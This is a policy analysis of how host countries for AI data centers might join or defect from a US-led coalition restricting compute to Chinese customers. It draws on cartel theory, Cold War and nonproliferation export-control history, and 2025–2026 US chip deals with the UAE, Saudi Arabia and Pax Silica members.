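Checks on customers that delay a data center's opening by three months cost its owner more than losing half of the typical state tax incentives would. A host that makes such checks a permit condition can avoid most of this cost by approving the project at normal speed and inspecting later.

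### The case for a democratic coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use their results to argue for a coalition of democracies led by the United States. They think the United States lacks the grid capacity, and perhaps the political support, to build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that it should not rely solely on Gulf autocracies for the rest. Its partners would gain investment and a say in how AI develops. A government also finds it easier to inspect and bargain with a company that has already sunk money into its territory. They want members to speed up each other's investments, protect supplies of critical minerals, research AI safety together and adopt common rules for reporting incidents.

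They also compare large hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and suggest that even a single-digit share of global compute would give a country or bloc leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. This is plausible for a sudden outage, which would immediately hurt everyone who depended on those machines. The argument is much weaker for a lasting refusal to supply compute, because world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, fast enough to replace a lost 5% in about three weeks. Oil importers have never had supply growth like that.

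The proposal is mainly a plan for building compute in friendly countries, and its membership is poorly suited to denying anyone compute. It leaves out the UAE, the most attractive site in its own model, where refused customers might well go. Many of the democracies it would include have little compute to withhold. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic, and Australia, Italy and South Korea have no known major concentrations of AI chips in operation. Proposals for middle powers to act without the United States face the same shortage of compute.

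The model also leaves out Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia. Its timelines are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and they exclude early land permits and planning. Its baseline ignores the effects of the war with Iran, and its hypothetical 100-megawatt center is too small for frontier training. Demand outweighs every cost in the model. A 5% increase in revenue raises a center's value by about 8.5%, while the UAE's whole advantage over the United States is worth 3.5%. If a loss of revenue has a similar effect, a host whose rules cost its operators even 5% of their revenue would lose more appeal than fast permits could restore.

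### Why a host might stay outside

A host can benefit from a coalition without joining it. Economists first studied this problem in cartels. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and colleagues modeled a cartel whose members limit output to keep the price high, while outside firms sell as much as they like at that price. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving, given how its departure would change the price, and no outsider would earn more by joining. They proved that with a finite number of firms, at least one cartel size is always stable. When there are few firms, one member's departure lowers the price noticeably, which can be enough to deter it from leaving.

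In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett applied the same test to treaties. No world government can force a country to stay in a treaty, so each member must prefer staying to leaving. He found that a treaty can keep many members when full cooperation would improve only slightly on what countries do separately, but often keeps only a few when the possible gains are large.

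Applying this to hosts requires separating the operator's income from the host's. A 100-megawatt center with revenue of nearly $200 million a month takes in about $2.4 billion a year, but little of that stays in the host country if the operator is foreign and the chips are imported. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' baseline, electricity costs less than 5% of revenue, or under $120 million a year, and the host gains only the part that exceeds the cost of generating the power. Suppose the host gains $15 million from electricity, $50 million from taxes and $15 million from jobs and local spending. These figures are invented, but a total of $80 million, a thirtieth of the operator's revenue, is not absurd.

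Suppose there are ten such hosts, each with one data center that serves customers the coalition would refuse. Suppose also that each host, member or not, gains security worth $30 million a year for every data center's worth of demand that goes unserved.

- If nobody joins, each host earns $80 million.
- If all ten join, each gives up its $80 million but gains ten times $30 million, or $300 million.
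- If one host then leaves and keeps its old customers, it gets nine times $30 million plus its $80 million, or $350 million.
- If it also takes over the business of two centers that other members closed to these customers, only seven centers' worth of demand goes unserved. The leaver gets $210 million in security and $240 million in income, or $450 million. The nine loyal members get $210 million each.

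Every host prefers a full coalition to none, but would do better still by being the only one to leave. Leakage strengthens the incentive to leave, because customers the coalition refuses can go to the host that left. As the coalition grows, it refuses more customers and fewer outside hosts compete for them, so the last country outside may be the hardest to recruit.

Members might threaten to dissolve the coalition if anyone leaves, which would reduce the leaver to $80 million. The leaver has good reason to doubt this threat, because dissolving the coalition would also reduce the other nine to $80 million, when they could have $210 million by carrying on without the leaver. The threat is more credible when the departing member is so large that the rules would achieve nothing without it, as might be true of Malaysia in a Southeast Asian coalition.

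Operators could give hosts more reason to stay outside the coalition. A company that expects $2.4 billion a year from a center could offer the host an extra 5% of revenue, or $120 million, which is more than the $80 million the host earns from the center. A coalition that wants to compensate a host has to replace only that $80 million. The negotiation should therefore start from the host's earnings, although operators will probably cite their own revenue.

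Barrett's result suggests that founders should choose a coalition's rules and members together. A ban on a handful of blacklisted firms could attract many members because it costs each host little, but banning all Chinese customers would cost some hosts a great deal. Founders who want the broader ban should expect fewer members or offer hosts something in return.

### How chip supply changes the decision

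The usual remedy is a club benefit, something valuable that only members receive. In the example, a host that leaves gains $150 million a year, so a club benefit worth more than that would keep it in the coalition.

Access to advanced chips could easily be worth more. Suppose the host also has four data centers serving permitted customers, each bringing it $80 million a year, and all four would eventually close without new American chips. Membership then protects $320 million a year. Staying in is worth $620 million, while leaving is still worth at most $450 million, because a host that left would also struggle to find chips for its new customers. The host would join even if no other host did, giving up $80 million to protect $320 million. The coalition would then depend on the supplier state to withhold chips from hosts that leave and keep supplying those that stay, rather than on hosts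 trusting each other.

Malaysia's behavior in November 2026 fits this account. After the new US rule took effect on November 19, Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reported that a deputy trade minister told the Malaysian parliament on November 30 that the country would comply with US rules on data centers that use American chips. He said the government had directed operators with advanced chips to follow the new rule. In June 2025, the same ministry had called leasing a commercial matter for the operators. The reversal does not prove the account, because Malaysia also had American investment to protect, and a directive is easier to issue than to enforce.

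Hosts that form a coalition on their own have no such chips to hand out. They could instead offer the fast approvals that Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend between allies. In their model, opening three months sooner is worth about $178 million to the owner of an American data center. Because that money goes to the owner, fast approvals will persuade a government to join only if they attract data centers that would otherwise have been built elsewhere.

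## Recruiting partners: what earlier export-control coalitions did

Supplier states used scarce goods to recruit partners long before AI chips existed. In 1951, the United States held back exports that Sweden and Switzerland needed until both agreed to restrict their trade with the Soviet bloc. At other times it has offered aid, threatened to list a country as a suspect destination, or appealed to fear of a common enemy. The United States did the recruiting in CoCom, in the UAE and Malaysia, in the ship-boarding agreements and in the controls on chipmaking tools, so these cases are better evidence about supplier-led coalitions than about ones that host countries form on their own.

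### CoCom and American aid

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Western body that tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The United States and its European NATO allies, except Iceland, set it up at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950 (Jensen-Eriksen, *No room for neutrality?*, 2019). Japan joined later, and by 1989 there were 17 members. Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member should sell to the East, including dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

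American aid gave Washington great leverage at first. In 1949, the United States sent Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in economic and military aid, three and a half times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. In the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, Congress threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate with the controls, according to a history by the National Academies.

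The simplest explanation for the allies' compliance is that they needed the money. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of why countries join one another's sanctions, gives more weight to credibility. A government hesitates to give up trade if it suspects that the leading state will soon lift its own sanctions. The leading state can reassure it by accepting costs of its own and committing itself through an international organization. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, focuses on the quality of American leadership. He argues that allies supported controls with a clear military purpose but resisted when Washington tried to weaken the whole Soviet economy.

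The timing suggests that American aid was only part of the reason the allies complied. CoCom relaxed its lists in 1954, a year after the Korean War ended and a year before Western Europe's trade with the East overtook American aid to the region. If aid had been the main reason for compliance, Washington could probably have kept the stricter lists longer. A reduced fear of war explains the change better, but the US government was also reviewing its own policy at the time, so the evidence is far from conclusive.

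The lists tended to grow again whenever American officials felt more threatened. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its partners to restrict personal computers, even those with common commercial uses. Lind and Mastanduno argue that longer lists weaken a coalition because they are harder to enforce and give partners more reason to defect.

Estimates of what CoCom achieved vary. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno, who collect these judgments, think the most important cause of the Soviet lag may have been the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing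 and spreading the technology it obtained. They do not see the same weakness in China's economy.

The best-known breach came to light in 1987. American intelligence analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had much more advanced propellers than before, which made them quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in violation of CoCom's rules. Both countries were members of CoCom, which relied on each member to police its own exporters. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of the 17 members that controlled re-exports.

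CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and is not aimed at any named country. Without an agreed enemy, this larger group accepted much weaker obligations than CoCom's members had. The participants keep a common control list, but each decides for itself whether to approve a sale.

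### How the neutral countries joined without joining

CoCom had a leakage problem from the beginning. Sweden and Switzerland had come through the Second World War with their industries intact and could make many of the goods that CoCom's members refused to sell. Both declined to join because they thought membership was incompatible with neutrality.

Jensen-Eriksen describes how the United States informally recruited Sweden into Western export controls. In October 1950, Sweden promised to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted Sweden to limit sales of its own goods, so it restricted and delayed shipments of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951, the American ambassador and Dag Hammarskjöld, then a Swedish state secretary, reached an unofficial agreement that Sweden would avoid such sales if possible.

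Switzerland had offered to hold its strategic exports to the "normal" level of 1949–50. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods to get more concessions. The two sides then argued about what counted as normal. On July 3, 1951, American negotiators reported in a telegram to the State Department that the Swiss proposal allowed $5 million a year in new orders for 24 kinds of goods, on top of about $6 million in existing commitments to be filled that year. They calculated that 1951 exports could be nearly twice the "normal" level, which was itself well above the 1947–48 average of about $3 million. Harold Linder, who led the American side, rejected the offer. The Swiss had also supplied figures for only part of the list, and according to the next day's telegram, the Americans replied that they could not agree to a deal after seeing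 only part of it.

The Hotz-Linder agreement, an oral understanding of July 23, 1951, cut many Swiss exports to an "essential" level. A data center host that promised today to keep rentals to Chinese customers at a normal level would have the same freedom to choose a convenient base year, and the choice would matter much more because demand is growing so fast.

The agreement did little harm to Switzerland, except to its machine exports, because Swiss trade with the East was already small and shrinking. The Swiss government ended it in September 1954, after CoCom had relaxed its own lists, but continued to restrict some exports. Jensen-Eriksen thinks the neutrals cooperated mainly because they feared American retaliation, though he adds that many of their officials and businessmen disliked communism and were glad to help.

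Finland had much more to lose, because communist countries bought between a fifth and a quarter of its exports and it shared a border with the Soviet Union. Finnish officials quietly cooperated to stop Western goods from going east, but they refused to halt sales of Finnish-made tankers and copper, and Washington had to accept this. An American screening committee in Helsinki monitored shipments to Finland, and another in Vienna did the same for Austria. When Austria's government liberalized trade in December 1955, it lost much of its ability to track goods.

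Staying outside CoCom did not always give a country more freedom. Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings from neutral Sweden bought them from NATO countries. Sweden constantly had to prove to Washington that it could be trusted, and it negotiated alone, while small CoCom members such as Denmark could join forces to block American proposals they disliked. A small host country could therefore gain more from a vote on a compute coalition's rules than from formal independence.

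By one rough measure, the neutrals also left a considerable gap in the embargo. They supplied about half of all non-communist exports to the socialist countries of Europe during the Korean War, and still close to 40% at the end of the 1950s. These figures greatly overstate the leakage of strategic goods because they cover all trade, most of which CoCom did not ban.

Relations with Switzerland remained awkward. According to the CIA's *Switzerland*, a declassified evaluation of the country's later technology controls, the Swiss government refused to consult American officials about especially sensitive exports because it thought this would amount to CoCom membership. It also refused to accept a US customs attaché and prosecuted few violators. By the mid-1980s, US law also allowed non-members whose controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's to receive the same treatment in US export licensing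 as members.

### The UAE and the threat of a bad list

The United Arab Emirates handled large quantities of foreign goods bound for other countries, many of them transshipped through its ports. In early 2007, BIS, the US export control agency, proposed a new "Country Group C" for "destinations of diversion concern", places from which American goods might be reaching forbidden buyers. Countries in the group would have faced tighter controls. The official *Record of Comments* (2007) lists nine responses, including four pages from the Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry.

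The UAE's economy minister held talks in Washington, and its cabinet approved a draft export control law. US officials then agreed to leave the UAE out of the group, according to a press report quoted by Export Law Blog. The draft became Federal Law 13 of 2007. Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE’s Export Control Regime* (2020) identifies this law as the basis of the country's controls. The sequence strongly suggests that the threat worked. But the UAE also had reason to repair its reputation in Washington, because Congress had forced the state-owned Dubai Ports World to give up its American port operations a year earlier.

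Enforcement was harder to obtain. In September 2007, American officials held a two-day workshop for the ministries, police and customs officers who would apply the law. According to a diplomatic cable that Scoop published as *Successful US-UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*, the head of the UAE team worried that the law would be harder to implement because his country was a trading nation rather than a manufacturing one. Malkawi, a law professor at the University of Sharjah, later wrote that the UAE had the widest gap between its export-control commitments and its compliance. The International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* still describes a thriving re-export business and warns American companies to check where their goods will end up.

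The UAE eventually got a better place on the American lists. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) reported that a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, removed it from two groups of countries subject to weapons-related restrictions and added it to a favored one. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* notes that BIS cited the UAE's help against Iran and thought an American export control officer stationed in the country reduced the risk of diversion. Advanced computing items still need licenses, with some exceptions. The threat of a bad listing had led the UAE to pass a law within a year. The favorable listing came 19 years after that and owed a lot to military cooperation.

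### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia came under pressure after authorities intercepted a Libya-bound shipment of gas centrifuge parts in 2003. The containers had a Malaysian company's label, and the parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. On April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction.

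Malaysia began drafting an export-control law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. The work took five years. Such a law offered Malaysia little extra security and might reduce its trade. Lieggi, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, notes that the government announced the act in April 2010, on the eve of a nuclear security summit that Barack Obama was hosting and Prime Minister Najib Razak was due to attend. The Project 2049 Institute's *Solar power’s future looking up in China* (2010), a news digest, reported that some saw the law as a last-ditch effort to spare Najib the embarrassment of arriving empty-handed. Obama met Najib on April 12 and congratulated him on the law, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Bilateral Meeting with Prime Minister Mohammed Najib* (2010).

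The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* covered transit, transshipment and brokering as well as exports, so it applied even to foreign goods passing through Malaysian ports. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* reports that violators whose actions caused deaths could face execution or life imprisonment.

However, a strict law is useful only for the items and activities it covers. In mid-2025, the act still did not cover AI servers, and the permits Malaysia then introduced apply only to chips that leave the country. A summit gave Malaysia a reason to pass the law by a particular date, but much less reason to keep updating it over the next 15 years.

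### Permission to board other people's ships

Registering foreign-owned ships may be the closest parallel to hosting foreign-owned computers. The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, has legal authority over it on the high seas. Owners often register abroad because it is cheaper or the rules are looser, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.; Allies Seek Right to Board Ships in WMD Search*. In 2004, Panama had nearly 5,000 oceangoing ships on its register and Liberia had about 1,500, most of them foreign-owned.

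In May 2003, George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. American officials wanted to search suspect ships quickly, so they approached the main flag states. Liberia signed an agreement on February 11, 2004, and Panama on May 12. The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2004) puts the two countries' combined share of world shipping at roughly 30%. Dozens of agreements with smaller flag states would have covered less of the world's fleet.

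The agreements work case by case, according to the US State Department. If the United States suspects a ship that claims to be Panamanian, it asks Panama to confirm the registration and, if necessary, to authorize a boarding, a search and possibly the detention of the ship and its cargo. Panama can make the same request about an American ship. Panama does not have to operate a navy or conduct the search, and it keeps exclusive jurisdiction over its ships. The procedure was familiar from earlier US agreements for catching drug smugglers. Representatives of Liberia's registry helped write the first agreement, according to MarineLink, which says it was to be the model for other flag states.

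The United States was asking for very little, which probably explains the quick agreement better than any promise or threat. A flag state that lets Americans search one ship in a thousand loses almost no revenue, and honest shipowners have little reason to move their registration.

It is harder to know how many shipments the agreements have stopped. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* reports early criticism that the initiative's effectiveness was hard to measure and that nobody could guarantee countries would take part evenly. Supporters reply that exercises and boarding agreements have made cooperation more routine. By 2019, 107 states had endorsed the initiative's principles, but these create no new law, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The boarding agreements are more useful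 than the endorsements because they set out exactly whom an official should call and what to ask for.

### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

The most recent case involves the machines that make AI chips. ASML's most advanced models use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits, while its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are less precise. Nikon and Canon of Japan also make lithography equipment. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019.

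After the United States introduced broad chip controls in late 2022, it pressed the Netherlands and Japan to match them. The Verge reported that the Dutch reached a deal with Washington in January 2023 and that their trade minister outlined it to parliament in March. The Netherlands then required licenses for its best DUV machines. Nikon and Canon also need government licenses to export to China, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng” nhằm bóp nghẹt ngành bán dẫn Trung Quốc*.

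Dutch alignment with American export controls was less voluntary than it looked. In October 2023, the United States began to restrict two further ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the grounds that they contained American parts. ASML struggled to get licenses from two governments, and Dutch members of parliament raised concerns about national sovereignty. In September 2024, the Dutch government regained formal authority over these exports by adopting matching restrictions and taking over the licensing, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported from Reuters.

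The EUV ban seems to have held, but China bought many of the DUV machines that remained legal. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's biggest chipmaker uses them to make AI processors for Huawei, though only about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with a normal 80%. The controls raised China's costs and limited what it could make, but they also gave it several years to stock up on machines that a later rule might ban.

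That later rule may be close. The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress on April 2, 2026, would restrict more DUV machines and, perhaps more importantly, the servicing of machines already in China. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If they don't, the Commerce Department would restrict the foreign equipment itself.

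The Dutch government calls the US MATCH Act's reach into other countries "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government prefers to decide on licenses case by case. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full servicing ban would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. On November 25, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government aimed to stop the bill from passing. By early December, however, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

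The dispute supports Lind and Mastanduno's prediction that partners become more reluctant as controls expand. It also fits Martin's point about the leader's own costs. The United States was allowing Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of older machines, and Dutch critics noticed. Nvidia has since stopped those sales, which may make the American request easier to defend.

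### Which methods worked

Coalitions usually used several methods at once, so the table pairs each method with the case that best illustrates it. The judgments about results are necessarily rough.

| Method | Best example | What the partners did | How well the control worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | CoCom allies under the Battle Act | Adopted common lists | Probably delayed Soviet technology, with serious breaches |
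| Access to American markets and supplies | Sweden and Switzerland, 1951 | Made informal concessions within about a year | Fairly well for listed goods, while other trade with the East continued |
| Threat of blacklisting | The UAE, 2007 | Passed a law within a year | Poorly at first, because enforcement lagged |
| Security guarantee | NATO members in CoCom; the Netherlands since 2019 | Cooperated, but defended their companies' sales | Well for the narrowest controls, less well as the lists grew |
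| Shared threat | CoCom during the Korean War | Accepted the strictest lists | Best while the fear lasted; members relaxed the lists in 1954 |

Threats and rewards worked well for getting a document, such as a statute or an agreement, by a date that Washington cared about. They worked less well for getting years of routine inspections and license refusals, because the recruiter can't easily see whether officials are doing the work. The exceptions were countries that had someone on the spot, such as Finland with its screening committee, or that kept needing American goods, such as Sweden, which needed the next delivery of strategic materials.

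A security guarantee seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation on export controls. Sweden had none and was sometimes stricter than NATO members, while the Netherlands has had one since 1949 and is lobbying against the MATCH Act.

American chips could play the role that strategic materials played in 1951, so a coalition that relies on them should be able to get promises quickly. Enforcement will depend on whether the supplier state can see who is using the chips after delivery.

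### Where the comparison with rented compute fails

The older controls stopped goods at borders. Customs officers could check a milling machine against a list, and boarding parties could check a ship's cargo the same way. An inspector who enters a data center in Johor will find legally imported chips and must consult the operator's records to learn who is using them. Earlier coalitions offer little guidance on checking a service that customers can use without moving the equipment.

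Renting also makes late enforcement more valuable. The Soviets kept the milling machines after investigators discovered the sale in 1987, but an operator can cut off an improper customer the day someone discovers the violation. The customer keeps only what it has already produced. If that includes the weights of a finished model, the loss may be as irreversible as the sale of a machine, and weights are much easier to move.

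Hosts also have more at stake than flag states. Panama could authorize a search without losing the shipowner's business, but a host that excludes a tenant may empty a building. Aolani, for example, planned a cluster of 36,000 chips in Malaysia for a single customer. A boarding agreement would be a good model for inspecting data centers, since the host would keep its jurisdiction and agree in advance on how to answer a request. But it would be of little help in estimating what a host would want in return for turning customers away.

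The MATCH Act's eight months for diplomacy would be short by CoCom's standards, but AI also develops faster. If the compute needed for frontier training doubles every six months, it grows about two and a half times in eight months, and a customer who expects a ban can use that time to train a model or rent compute elsewhere.

Finally, the hosts' ties with China are much closer than Switzerland's were with the Soviet bloc. Finland is a better comparison. Washington asked it to stop re-exporting Western goods and reluctantly accepted that it would sell its own. Malaysia could offer the same bargain for chips that leave the country, and since July 2025 it largely has. Rented compute is harder to classify as American or Malaysian, because the chips are American but the land, the electricity and much of the income belong to Malaysia.

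## Recruiting partners for AI: country tiers, bilateral deals and Pax Silica

Since January 2025, the United States has tried three ways of recruiting host countries, which differ mainly in what a country must do to get American chips. The Biden administration sorted countries into tiers and set what each tier could buy. The Trump administration dropped the tiers, negotiated separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and invited a larger group of states to sign the Pax Silica declarations.

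### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy unlimited AI chips, while China, Iran and other adversaries could buy none, according to Monte Caseros Total's *Para Trump, es una nueva era de trato*, a Spanish version of a May 2025 press report. Every other country faced a cap, set by default at roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, and operators that accepted security conditions could apply for more.

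Biden's officials wanted the largest data centers to be in the United States and allied countries rather than in the Middle East, where energy and capital were cheap. They distrusted the UAE's and Saudi Arabia's ties with China. They also expected the caps to limit China's use of data centers in third countries, a problem that later arose in Malaysia.

The middle tier contained many countries that considered themselves American partners. Poland faced a limit on the chips it could buy, while Germany, its neighbor and fellow EU member, did not. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* also lists Iceland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe among the friendly states left out of the top tier. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the UAE, India and Singapore objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. Many middle-tier countries had no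 plans to install anything like 50,000 H100s, so they probably objected more to their rank than to the limit on chips. Nvidia and Oracle also protested.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. The trade lawyer Swanson lists partners' anger at their "second-tier" status among the department's reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the department should have reported its announcement to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the planned repeal was not yet ready for review, but that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule covered by the Congressional Review Act. The tiers stayed in the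 Code of Federal Regulations, never enforced, until the new rule on remote access to chips repealed them on November 19, 2026.

Dropping the tiers left much of the world with no limit on advanced chips. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the department's regulations still required a license for these chips worldwide, but it enforced this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. Malaysia and Indonesia were outside those groups. ChinaTalk estimates that Johor and Batam added 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, seven times the two countries' combined default cap. The tiers might not have prevented all of this growth, because approved operators could have exceeded the caps, but officials in Washington would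 have had an occasion to ask who the tenants were. The rule's control on model weights would also have restricted some cloud services for Chinese AI developers.

In early 2026, the Commerce Department considered tiers based on project size. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft in which buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Medium-sized projects would need prior authorization and have to allow American inspectors on site. An organization that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would need security assurances from its government and have to invest in American AI infrastructure. Basing the requirements on size might have avoided the dispute over how countries were ranked, but the investment condition could have doubled the cost of the largest projects. The department withdrew the draft in March.

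### Separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had been in the middle tier. In May 2025, the month the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, Donald Trump visited both countries and agreed on much larger chip sales. The United States reached a preliminary agreement with the UAE on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Nvidia announced similar plans with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company.

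Actual approvals were much smaller. In November 2025, Humain got permission to buy 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, and said it would need 400,000 over the following four years. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the first approval equaled almost 90,000 H100s, so one Saudi company could already buy more than the default cap would have allowed the whole country. The full 400,000 would equal about a million H100s, roughly the amount the Institute for Progress estimates China rents abroad. The Gulf operators' choice of customers could therefore matter a great deal within a few years.

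The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Thousands of chips in November 2025; no license needed for listed recipients since July 2026 | 35,000 Blackwell chips for Humain; later purchases also need US approval |
| Delivered | A first batch by May 2026, number not public | A first Nvidia shipment, number not public; AMD systems running by August 2026 |
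| Next stage | First 200 megawatts of a five-gigawatt campus | About 6,000 Nvidia chips from late 2026 and 21,000 from mid-2027 |
| Investment in return | $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years | Reportedly a dollar in American AI infrastructure for each dollar spent at home |
| Main known users | UAE government, G42, American companies | Humain's cloud customers, American companies |

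The UAE figures come mainly from Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), which reports a speech by the UAE's ambassador in Washington. The $1.4 trillion he cited covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI, and it is hard to tell how much of it the UAE would have invested anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, the matching condition on AI infrastructure applied to both countries.

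The Saudi plans have shrunk at each step from announcement to installation. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reported that Humain had received its first Nvidia shipment and planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia units within three years. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), from October, describes a new agreement for about 27,000 units. An unnamed American client is to get 50 of the 84 megawatts, but that share is part of the capacity planned for 2027, which still depends on final agreements.

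War complicates the plans in both countries. Nvidia said it remained committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Four days earlier, a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport had killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia then postponed its main investment conference to 2027.

### License-free chips for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, the United States stopped requiring licenses for AI chips bound for certain recipients in the UAE. These are UAE government agencies (excluding state-owned corporations), the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies still need licenses but can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The Commerce Department also promised to look favorably on applications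 involving the Emirati company MGX.

G42 and Core42's approval lapses on April 6, 2027, unless the department decides otherwise, and they must apply again if they have not become American companies by then. This condition is striking because the deal is supposed to give the UAE an AI industry. If the two companies met it, the United States would become the operator's home state as well as the supplier state, and it could try to give orders directly to the people who can close a customer's account.

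In the meantime, officials have less control under the exemption because they can no longer attach new conditions to each shipment to an approved recipient. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would be no more room for debate within the administration. The earlier licenses had been contentious partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. Warren repeated that concern and said the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought a stake in a Trump crypto company. The Jerusalem Post carried a report, *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, that presented the exemption as a reward for that aid.

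The July exemption requires every end user of the exempt chips to be on the approved list. But BIS had previously treated renting as a service outside its regulations, so in July a company that rented capacity from G42 probably did not count as an end user. The November rule narrows this gap because BIS placed it among the end-use controls, which the July exemption explicitly leaves in force.

Other safeguards are hard to judge. Khaleej Times mentions rigorous security assurances, joint oversight and a "Regulated Technology Environment", but an outsider can't tell from these phrases who reads the customer records or how often. The American export control officer in the UAE at least has few large operators to watch, so the job is more manageable than it would be in Johor.

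### What the Pax Silica members have signed

Pax Silica began on December 12, 2025, when the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed a declaration on the supply chains behind AI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. It covers minerals, energy, chip manufacturing, data centers and networks, which earlier American programs had handled separately. Members contribute different resources. The Atlantic Council mentions Australia's minerals, Japanese and Korean chipmaking, and the Gulf states' energy and capital.

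By November 2026, governments had signed three different texts under the Pax Silica name.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on secure AI supply chains |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Preference for growth over strict AI regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 15, 2026 | 10 | Shared definitions of what to protect; plans for working groups |

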